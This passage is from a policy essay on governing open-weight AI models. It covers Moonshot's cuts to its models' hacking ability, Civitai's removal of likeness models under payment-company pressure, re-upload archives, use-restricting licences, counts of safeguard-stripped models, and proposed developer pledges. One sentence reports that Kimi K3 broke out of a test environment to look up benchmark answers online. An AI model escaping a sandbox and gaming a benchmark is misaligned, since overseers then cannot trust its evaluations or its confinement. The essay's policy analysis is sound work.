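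Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided whether to restrict them. He points out that Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai, often cited as evidence that Beijing has chosen openness, encouraged open source but also called for security and control. He notes that the government could have stopped the release of K3 or GLM-5.2 and did not, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests might change its mind. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

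The October draft fits Webster's view best. It describes AI-written malware as a danger to national security, yet makes it easy to publish a model that might write such malware. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on schedule during the consultation, and the government did not visibly object. The evidence therefore points to continued openness in the short term. But a licence that is automatic today gives officials advance notice of each release and a procedure they could later use to refuse one. The US government has no comparable general procedure for American open-weight models.

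### Why Moonshot made the cuts

Moonshot says it set the limit because dangerous abilities should spread gradually, so that defenders can keep up. It also argues that open models help organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review. The comparison it published gives this account some support, because a company interested only in appearances could have announced the filtering without admitting how little it achieved.

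The company also had reasons it did not mention. The US government was still accusing it of distillation and of using banned chips, and K3 had attracted more scrutiny in August when it broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Filtering out hacking data weakens the security argument for banning Chinese models, though it does not answer the accusations about distillation or chips. A ban would be costly for Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the programming start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to build its coding agent and that the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to another. No public evidence shows that these or any other customers asked for the cuts.

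Pressure from Beijing may also explain the filtering. The October draft is very unlikely to have caused it, because Moonshot released the finished model a week later and training at this scale takes longer than that. The earlier talks could have influenced the company even if it wasn't involved. Press reports name Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as participants but not Moonshot, which would still have known about the talks from the news by early July at the latest. It could reasonably have expected that releasing an open-weight model with record hacking skills would encourage officials to restrict the next one.

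Moonshot measured a dangerous ability, reduced it somewhat and published the result. Apart from the company's own statement, its motives can only be inferred from timing and interests. It is therefore hard to attribute its decision to outside influence, whether a threat of sanctions, a voluntary pledge or a private word from an official. Z.ai faced many of the same pressures and had signed both sets of commitments, but it published GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards.

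The cuts also seem to have done Moonshot little harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. The company could therefore still sell it as one of the best programming models available. In this respect Moonshot resembles the large armed groups that gave up landmines they no longer needed much. Developers will face a harder choice when they have to remove something their customers want, or keep a whole model private while a rival publishes one just as capable.

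## Model hubs, licences and payment companies as limits on users

People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro have not signed any pledge, and Moonshot usually does not know who they are. Only companies whose services these users need can still limit what the users do.

Suppose someone alters an open-weight model and posts it on a model hub. Other people then make compressed copies that fit on home computers and post them on other hubs and on registries, from which a program can fetch a model by name. Any of these sites can refuse the file, and a cloud host can decline to run it. If anyone distributing or hosting the model charges money, a payment company can refuse to process the payments. If somebody builds the model into a phone app, Apple or Google can remove the app from their stores, but people can use a model in a browser or on a desktop computer without an app store. A person who downloads a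 small model for free and runs it on a laptop deals only with the hub, and only during the download.

### What payment companies demanded of Civitai

Civitai is an American site where people share models that generate images. Most are small add-ons that teach a larger model a style, a character or one person's face, and a good home computer can train one quickly. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged as depicting a celebrity, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,100 such models that they examined more closely, most of them from Civitai, 96% depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, estimated that about 15% of the site's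 221,304 add-ons imitated real people, or roughly 33,000, which is close to the first count.

Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, but the rules applied only to what users posted on the site. A model could stay up if its sample images were innocent, whatever people made with it off the site.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find. Even so, from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai told users it had months of money left and would add bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

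On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be done that week. Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, signed a few days earlier, which made it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But the act covers images, not the models used to make them, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted in July that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools. The payment companies' demand is therefore the more likely reason Civitai deleted the models when it did. Civitai had previously defended these models, and many of its users wanted them, so this is a clearer case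 of outside pressure than most of the pledges AI companies have signed.

Civitai complied, but in July it still had no processor to handle card payments on its main site. In October it relaunched a separate site that accepted cards and had no sexual content, while the main site continued to allow adult material (Civitai, 2025).

Many users had moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing models from Civitai. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornography and celebrity likenesses and switched off the import tool, citing "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" (quoted in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, 2025). Tensor.Art could not keep the business for long because it depended on the same card networks as Civitai, whereas a DNA company that questions its customers can lose them to one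 that doesn't.

Payment companies make awkward regulators because they aren't accountable to voters and a site they drop has no obvious way to appeal. Civitai complained that they treat AI sites as high-risk even when the content is legal and moderated. Civitai's ban also removed models that people could have used for satire, such as two of Vladimir Putin. Payment companies acted here because they did not want their names linked to this kind of pornography, and they may not worry about a programming model that is also good at hacking in the same way.

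### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July 2025, more than 5,000 were back online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers had organised on the chat service Discord and used software to copy models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that a search on Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The reporter found the 5,000 through a separate archive site that matched the original names to the copies, so other copies may have existed elsewhere. The known copies amounted to only about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted.

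In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight hubs up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. An archive site listed 8,318 of them, including 997 that Civitai had removed but people could still get through the archive. Much of the copying happened before the May ban. Of the archive's models dated April 2025, 79% arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. The study covers many kinds of prohibited content and found models by keyword, so it cannot show what share of the 50,000 survived.

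People who know where to look rely heavily on the archive. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask for fake sexual images, over six weeks in early 2026. Nearly all of the 1,451 sexual models that users shared there came through the archive, and 63% of the models from it had been deleted from their original hub at least once. The 63% figure makes deletion look less effective than it is, because the researchers counted only links that still worked, which excluded models that had disappeared for good.

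None of these studies repeated the download count after the ban, so the ban's effect on use is uncertain. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of models and other tools on 4chan in July and August 2025. At least one maker of likeness models was distributing them by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers without a hub.

Demand did not fall either. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three forums until September 2025. They used activity in other pornographic sections of the same forums to estimate how much to expect. The 4chan request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected, and a deepfake section on another forum received about 740 more. The study was designed to test the effect of the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake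 site, in early May. Civitai's ban came less than three weeks after that closure, so nobody can separate the effects of the three events. The 4chan estimate is also weak because there were so few comparison boards that the result had at least a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

Newer technology has also made the ban less relevant. Cui and colleagues found that about 56% of the fake images and videos on the 4chan board depicted people who were not famous. Newer general-purpose models can work from a single photograph, so users no longer need a separate model for each person. Civitai could identify and delete a model named after an actress, but a hub cannot remove a general image model without taking it from legitimate users too. Hubs face the same problem with open-weight programming models that can also be used for hacking.

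### The rules of Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest general model hub. China blocks it, and Chinese developers have ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, as a domestic alternative. Wang and colleagues compared the two hubs' published rules on image models:

| Type of content | Hugging Face | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Restricted | Restricted |
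| Likenesses of real people, including deepfakes | Restricted | Restricted |
| Hate and extremism | Restricted | Restricted |
| Other explicit sexual content | No rule | Restricted |
| Gore and cruelty | Restricted | No rule |
| Illegal drugs and other regulated goods | Restricted | No rule |
| Political misinformation | No rule | Restricted |

The study found 621 of the prohibited or restricted models on Hugging Face and 20 on ModelScope. ModelScope may remove more of them, but people may also upload fewer there or label them less openly. The study does not count removals on either hub. It also covers only image models, so it doesn't show how the hubs treat a language model that can hack or explain how to make a weapon.

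Hugging Face's rules on likeness models are less clear than the table suggests. They prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent". Hawkins and colleagues think another clause, on content published without the consent of the people represented, covers likeness models in general, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids them.

Hugging Face removes models mainly when somebody complains. In July 2025, the models described in 404 Media's report were still online more than a week after it came out. The news site Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, and the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the main uploaders. It had also disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, in 2022, after the model's creator used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Later, it removed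 several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

Hugging Face could find many re-uploaded models without waiting for complaints. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and 404 Media used it to trace copies. Hugging Face could check new uploads against such a list, much as DNA companies check orders against a database of dangerous sequences. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, so this would catch people who copy models in bulk but not someone trying to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes and tell one another what they have removed.

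Hugging Face also lets developers gate a model, so users must log in, accept the developer's terms and sometimes wait for approval before downloading it. This gives the developer a name, or at least an email address, for each user. But anyone who gets through can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. Meta has long gated its Llama models, yet Llama is the most common starting point for altered models from Western developers.

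### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers publish weights under a licence that prohibits certain uses. Google's terms for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), restrict sexually explicit content, among other things. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement, so in theory the restrictions still apply however many times the model is modified. Other developers release weights without such restrictions, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

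Normally, only the developer could sue over a breach, because the licence is its agreement with the user. Someone harmed by a deepfake or a cyberattack would have to rely on other law. The developer would also face difficulties under both copyright and contract law. Copyright protects human creative work, and it is doubtful whether that includes the numbers that automated training produces. A contract binds only people who agreed to it, so someone who got a copy from a stranger without the terms may not be bound. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley raised doubts of this kind in a December 2024 article. They reported that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce such terms, although users regularly broke them and some developers had suspended accounts.

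Developers who build on a model also tend to leave its restrictions out of their own licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that use them on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Only 0.4% of projects kept the obligations of a model licence that restricts use, while 25.3% kept copyleft terms, which require people to share their changes under the same licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traced 87,639 chains from training data to finished applications, warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". These figures show that developers further down the chain often never see the restriction, but they don't measure how many people misuse the models. A missing label also does not necessarily end the legal duty to comply.

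A licence can still limit users through a company that wants to stay on good terms with the developer. In July 2025, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, changed its policy to prohibit sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would stop offering Stability AI's core models in its own image generator to comply. Civitai had reason to worry about breaking the policy because it had a business to protect and its services were public. Neither reason applied to a person running an old copy of a model at home.

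### How many altered models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for language models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts had posted 52% of the copies. The number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. The share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to roughly half from spring 2025 onwards. 10a Labs thinks this is because Alibaba's Qwen models are widely available, not because people who remove safeguards prefer Chinese models.

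Removing one of these models from Hugging Face does little to limit access once others have copied it, since the copies are on separate accounts and registries. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. The researchers do not say whether the hub or the owner removed it. Either way, the originals and other people's copies would have remained.

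The best figures on popularity are older. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), using a different definition, counted 11,598 such models on Hugging Face up to March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The average is misleading because fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, while one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 20 million. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose base model that many people downloaded for ordinary work. Hugging Face had marked 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences, a label that warns users without removing the file.

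10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended an altered model. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could also serve legitimate purposes. Some users want a model that will write violent fiction or help test the security of their own network, so a count of altered models overstates the number of dangerous users.

### Would a ban on hubs and clouds work?

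Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that the United States could ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. People would need a hub such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, all of which are subject to American law. He expects a ban to push dangerous models onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary users. The ban would need new legal authority because export controls largely exempt published weights.

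The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, gives the usual reply that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway, because published weights spread around the world in minutes.

The evidence on altered models supports MacCarthy's point about casual users, who take whatever is easy to find and give up if nothing is. Among the GitHub projects that 10a Labs studied, 43% mentioned Ollama, a registry that lets users install a model with one command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New projects became more common in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before the surge in altered models. Convenience seems to have mattered more than supply, so removing a model from the easiest sources would probably reduce its use.

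Civitai's case also weakens the argument that banned models will move abroad. The archive relied heavily on Hugging Face, an American hub, where Wang and colleagues found 3,820 of its files, uploaded by only 424 accounts. A law requiring Hugging Face to remove those files would have disrupted the archive, at least until its volunteers found another host. But ModelScope and other foreign hubs could still offer models that the United States had banned, which is why MacCarthy wants China to cooperate.

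Peng is right about determined users, who will search forums, use torrents and learn to run the software themselves. The hardware they need depends on the model. About 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the largest of these is 4 gigabytes, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop and to download in about five minutes at 100 megabits a second. Users don't need a cloud company to run it, so a ban could stop only the download.

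At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 2.8-terabyte file, which would take about two and a half days to download on the same connection. Just holding it in memory takes about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, or $600,000 at $30,000 each. Stronger compression would perhaps halve that. A well-funded criminal group could buy this equipment, but most people would have to rent it.

For models of this size, cloud companies could therefore enforce a ban more effectively than hubs, but they would have to check what runs on their computers. A company that offers a ready-made model knows which one it is running and can refuse to offer it. Many will not refuse unless something compels them, since two such companies were offering 3,930 of the image models that Wang and colleagues identified. A company that only rents out computers may not know what its customers load onto them. The US rule on remote access to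 chips does not help here, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on which model the customer runs.

Whether stopping casual users is enough depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 100 are determined, and a ban stops 90% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones. That leaves 1,080 misusers. If all 10,000 would have made fake sexual images of a classmate, the ban prevents 89% of the harm. If only the determined users could carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, it prevents 10%.

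Determined users can also supply casual ones. On the 4chan board, most people who asked for images could not make them, and a small group with the skills and hardware did it for them, often for free. Others charge for this work, and Wang and colleagues found one operation, linked to 668 models, that displayed 914 completed commissions. A criminal with a large hacking model could similarly sell access to it, and the buyers would need neither the weights nor the chips. A seller who wants to reach many customers has to advertise and collect payment, which gives payment companies another chance to intervene, though cryptocurrency makes them easier to avoid.

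## What the cases share, and what could reach open-weight developers and users

Civitai deleted its banned models because it needed card payments. The volunteers who copied those models needed very little from anyone, so they could carry on. How much each actor depended on others also explains much of what happened in the other cases.

| Outsider | What it wanted from others | What the limit cost it | Could anyone see a breach? | Who could punish it | Result |
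|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups that might lay mines | Recognition, mine clearance | A cheap weapon, though many signers had little use for it | Sometimes, if the government let inspectors in | Geneva Call, by publicity alone | Probably less mine use by some signers |
| DNA suppliers with no duty to screen | Customers and a good reputation | Staff time and lost orders | Yes, by placing test orders | Almost nobody outside France, until US funding rules take full effect in 2027 | 36 of 38 shipped a test order |
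| Taiwan | Trade and recognition | A CFC phase-out, and paperwork for chemicals | Only partly | Trading partners | It adopted the ozone timetable but bought restricted chemicals from China |
| Foreign makers of chips and chipmaking machines | American equipment, software and staff | Large Chinese customers | Sometimes, by taking chips apart | The US government and its allies | Chinese developers got fewer chips, but smuggled, rented or replaced some |
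| Encryption programmers and users | Almost nothing that officials could withhold | The freedom to share their software | Yes, the programs were public | US prosecutors | They never accepted the limit, and the government relaxed it |
| Developers that signed at Seoul | Goodwill and access to regulated markets | Tests, disclosure and perhaps a delayed model | Yes for missing documents, rarely for private tests | Nobody under the commitments | Some published frameworks and others missed the deadline |
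| Moonshot | Probably foreign customers and freedom from sanctions | Apparently little | Partly, since anyone can test the released model | Washington or Beijing | It removed about a sixth of the new hacking ability |
| Civitai | Card payments | At least 50,000 models and many users | Yes, its listings were public | Payment companies | It deleted the models, and at least a tenth reappeared |

Outsiders gave up something valuable mainly when another party controlled something they could not replace. TSMC, for example, dropped one of its largest customers within four months of a new American rule. The pressure was much weaker where a substitute existed, as when China supplied Taiwan with chemicals that other countries would not sell. Pledges that carried little pressure mostly attracted signers with little to lose. The landmine deed is a partial exception because it had some effect, according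 to the best available study, even though its only sanction is publicity.

Limits could fail even when a breach was visible. It was widely known that PGP, the encryption program, had left the United States, but nobody could recall the copies. Published model weights cannot be recalled either, whereas DNA companies and armed groups can still change their behavior after a breach.

Moonshot fits these patterns poorly, since nobody is known to have demanded its cuts. FARC, the Colombian rebel movement, is another exception, because it began clearing mines without signing the deed. Eight such different cases can't establish which factor mattered most, but they suggest what to look for in each party that handles an open-weight model.

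### Which mechanisms could reach whom

A large Chinese developer needs computing power, paying customers and its government's tolerance, and the government has the most leverage over it. As Webster pointed out, Beijing could have stopped Kimi K3 and did not. The October draft on technology exports would also simplify licences for Chinese companies that run computing centres abroad, AsiaOne reports. Officials could then grant or withhold that benefit. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

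To become an effective check, Beijing would have to turn its automatic licence into a real review and care more about what a model can do than about how widely it spreads. It has commercial reasons not to. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which cheap, open models attract users around the world, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but may not continue.

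American chip controls could delay a Chinese release if the dangerous model needed more chips than its developer could buy, rent or smuggle. Washington could also offer chips in return for restraint. A voluntary pledge would work only if foreign customers insisted on it, and so far they have preferred good models at low prices.

Smaller developers elsewhere often have government backing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. If Alibaba filtered dangerous biology out of Qwen, a ministry adapting Qwen to its national language would get the filtered version, along with any dangerous biology Alibaba had left in, without having to agree to anything. This route works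 if the original developer cooperates and the later one has no reason to put the missing knowledge back.

Projects that train their own models depend on their funders. A ministry could make safety tests a condition of funding, much as the US government will attach conditions on synthetic DNA to its own funding. But the ministry would have to want to know the results, and a small team would need a shared laboratory to run the tests. Many governments fund these projects mainly to gain independence. An article in Lawfare compares China's open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment China supplied to poorer countries, some of which then found it hard to do without. A foreign demand for inspections may strengthen governments' fear of such dependence.

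Laws based on the size of a training run will miss many of these projects. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of that. Cloud companies have more influence because few countries have enough AI chips of their own. To use that influence, the companies would have to know what a customer was training and be willing to lose the business.

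Hubs and cloud hosts are easier to reach because they have registered offices, bank accounts and customers. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, and favours relying on them over export controls. A host can't evaluate every file, so someone it trusts would have to tell it which models to refuse. It would also need a legal duty, or pressure from a payment company, before it turned away business. American chip licences already require some buyers to screen their customers. The licences could also limit which models a data centre may run, although this wouldn't affect chips the data centre already owns.

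An anonymous person who modifies models needs a copy of the weights, a computer and some skill. Pledges and licence conditions have little effect on someone nobody can identify. A limit works on this person only if the dangerous ability was never in the model, if the model is too large for private hardware, or if the person needs a hub or a payment company to reach an audience. The police can also investigate after a crime. None of the mechanisms in the table offers much protection against small models that already contain a dangerous ability.

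### A deed for open-weight developers

Nobody has offered AI developers a pledge as strict as Geneva Call's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai co-wrote and published in November, probably comes closest. It appeared 21 months after Z.ai's deadline under the Seoul commitments, and after the company had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. It is also guidance for developers in general, so it doesn't settle whether Z.ai will hold back its own next model. But a leading Chinese developer has now accepted in print that open releases need a wider margin of safety than hosted ones. A deed could build on that with five clauses.

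The first would require tests before release. A signatory would fine-tune a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test both that copy and the one it planned to publish. It would then wait a fixed time before releasing the weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3, which was long enough for outside institutes to test it, and 12 days with K3.1 Pro. A month would allow harder tests at a moderate commercial cost.

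These tests measure only what people know how to get a model to do at the time. Someone may find a better method a year later, when nobody can withdraw the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to act on earlier signs of danger. For example, if the developer of a hosted model adds safeguards once the model can complete half of a set of simulated attacks, an open-weight developer might have to act when its model can complete a quarter.

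A second clause would set capability lines. Tse and colleagues use yellow lines as early warnings that more safety measures are needed, and red lines for unacceptable outcomes, in areas including cyberattacks and biological threats. Under a deed, a model that passed a yellow line would need outside tests, and the developer would keep the weights private if it passed a red line. Every signatory would accept the same lines, whereas each company writes its own under the Seoul commitments. If a model fell between the two lines, its developer could release the weights to a limited group first, which would fit the tiered approach the Centre for Future Generations proposes.

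This clause would be the hardest to write. Geneva Call and the MILF disagreed about whether a bomb with a string was a banned mine, even though it was a simple physical object. Hacking skill is harder to define because it comes in degrees and overlaps with ordinary programming. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable measurements, a model that passes a badly defined limit will spread worldwide. A limit that is too strict would block every good programming model, and no large developer would sign.

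The clause would also have to cover what happens when someone else publishes a dangerous model first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to that from models and other technology people already have. By this measure, once one developer publishes a dangerous model, a second similar one adds little. If the deed used marginal risk alone, a single breach could free every signatory to cross the line. The landmine deed applies whatever the enemy does, but AI companies would probably refuse such a strict promise, as Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause suggests. A workable compromise might let signatories match a model that is already public, but not exceed it.

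Under a third clause, developers would filter their training data. Like destroying a stockpile, filtering removes the dangerous material instead of relying on a promise not to use it, and every copy of the weights retains the effect. The clause should concentrate on biology and chemistry, where filtering works better than it does for hacking. It should also cover the earliest stage of training, which Moonshot's cuts did not. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the training data from the weights, so inspectors would have to see the filtering process. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how effective any safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be, so the clause should allow for better methods.

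The fourth clause would let outside testers examine a model before its weights are published. Moonshot seems unlikely to give unreleased weights to CAISI, which belongs to the same department that restricts Moonshot's access to chips. Testers could instead work on the developer's own servers with the model's refusals switched off, and teams from two countries could run the same tests and compare results. A government could still forbid this, as Turkey did when it kept inspectors away from the PKK.

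The deed's last clause would require an independent custodian to publish the test results and name any signatory that broke the deed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Since anyone with enough hardware can test a published model, outsiders would almost certainly notice if a developer crossed a clear public line. By the break-even calculation for armed groups, the developer would then obey only if it stood to lose more from exposure than it would gain from the release.

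At present, developers lose very little by being exposed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that they may also have little incentive to disclose how they manage these risks. The deed would therefore need to offer a reward, as the landmine deed sometimes does with mine clearance. Public agencies could prefer models from signatories, and testing institutes could lend signatories computing power for safety tests, which several Chinese developers say they lack.

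### What carries over from armed groups

The legal form would transfer well, because signing the landmine deed does not change a group's status. A company on the US Entity List could sign a similar document without the US government having to change its opinion of the company. Long technical talks before signing would be at least as useful as they were with the MILF. Unfortunately, the selection effect would also carry over, because the developers most willing to sign would be those that already test their models carefully.

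Geneva Call's way of correcting a breach would not work for open-weight models. A private warning can stop an armed group from laying more mines, but it comes too late once a model has been published. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before release, when the developer is under the greatest pressure to launch.

Users also have no commander who could sign for them. Alibaba can discipline its engineers, but it has no authority over the people who made those 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Some may weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data did in research cited by Tse and colleagues. If Alibaba found a flaw and published a corrected model, it could not make anyone switch. A deed could therefore bind the developer's conduct until release, but little of what happens afterward.

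### Ten developers, and the value of delay

Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one releases its model, after which anyone can copy it. To raise the chance that all ten hold back to 90%, each developer would have to hold back with about 99% probability.

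Real developers watch one another. If all ten obeyed the same law or feared the same scandal, they would tend to make the same choice, and the chance that all of them hold back could rise to as much as 95%. If some held back and others were tempted to take their customers, that chance could fall to 50%. A common rule can therefore achieve more than ten separate promises of the same strength.

The outcome also depends far more on the least careful developer than on the average level of care. Suppose nine developers each hold back with 99% probability and the tenth with 50%. The average is still about 94%, but the chance that all ten hold back is only 46%. If the nine were certain to hold back, that chance would rise only to 50%, so a pledge that only careful companies sign improves the odds very little. Raising the tenth developer's probability to 95% instead would bring the chance to 87%.

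But partial restraint can still delay a release considerably. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of holding back in any given year, the first release comes after about two and a half years on average. At 98%, it comes after about five and a half. These numbers are only illustrative, and a new method or cheaper chips could increase the number of developers.

A delay helps if defenders use the time to prepare. If they repaired a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 53% would still be vulnerable after six months, so attackers would find about half as many targets. The benefit is smaller where systems never get repaired, or where protection takes years to build, as with some vaccines. A delay also holds back security teams that rely on open-weight models, because they have to wait for the better model too.

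R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. In most cases it probably only determines who has easy access, but that still stops some casual misusers and gives defenders some time.

### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so their two governments could reach those developers without waiting for a treaty. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) argues that both governments have reason to try, because a serious incident would probably turn the public in both countries against open models. It also warns that separate national rules will become harder to align. The two governments have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about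 nuclear weapons. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their new dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A common test for open-weight models would fit that agenda.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose much more modest talks, in which the two countries would exchange technical practices without negotiating and would exclude open-source policy and export controls. The slow start supports their caution, since the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Yet MacCarthy's proposal for banning dangerous open models through hubs and clouds depends partly on Chinese cooperation, so excluding open-source policy would make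 such a ban harder to achieve. Officials could first discuss how to measure a dangerous ability and decide later what score should stop a release.

China would give up more under such an agreement, because its companies lead in open models. An agreement on publication would also not limit military use of unpublished models. Anthropic's main worry is that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for repression or military superiority, and it considers whether the models have open weights irrelevant to that worry. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. This is a good reason not to expect too much from rules on open weights, but they could still help against criminals, who depend far more on what developers publish.

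### Bans through hosts, and safer models from democracies

A ban enforced through hosts would be most defensible if it applied only to models that had failed a published test, and mainly to those too large to run on private hardware. It would not have to stop every copy. When the US government exempted published weights from its January 2025 controls, it wrote that the benefits of open release "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" allows for a different judgement about a more dangerous model.

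Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and give other countries the lead in open models. This is a strong argument against a general ban on open weights, but a weaker one against a narrow ban that also covers foreign models, because American developers would then face the same test as their competitors.

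Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather compete with Chinese models than prohibit them. He proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay for open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards, but only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models where they suit the work. Finally, he wants closed-model companies to consider selling the right to train on their models' answers, so that American open-weight developers could legally do what Washington accuses Moonshot of doing.

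The proposal has an advantage over most voluntary pledges because it pays developers to accept a limit. It could also give governments a safer base for their national models. Hedlin adds that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had advanced open models of its own, because a proposal that restricted only Chinese companies would look like an attempt to hold them back.

The main weakness of the subsidy is that the dangerous model would still be available. Ordinary businesses might switch to an American model that is as good and as cheap as Kimi, but a criminal would keep using whichever worked best. If the safety standard were too loose, the subsidy would pay for another capable model that attackers could use. Whether it is worth spending so much therefore depends on whether the safeguards would last, which researchers have not yet shown, and on how many later developers would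 build on the safer model.

### Whether restriction only moves the risk

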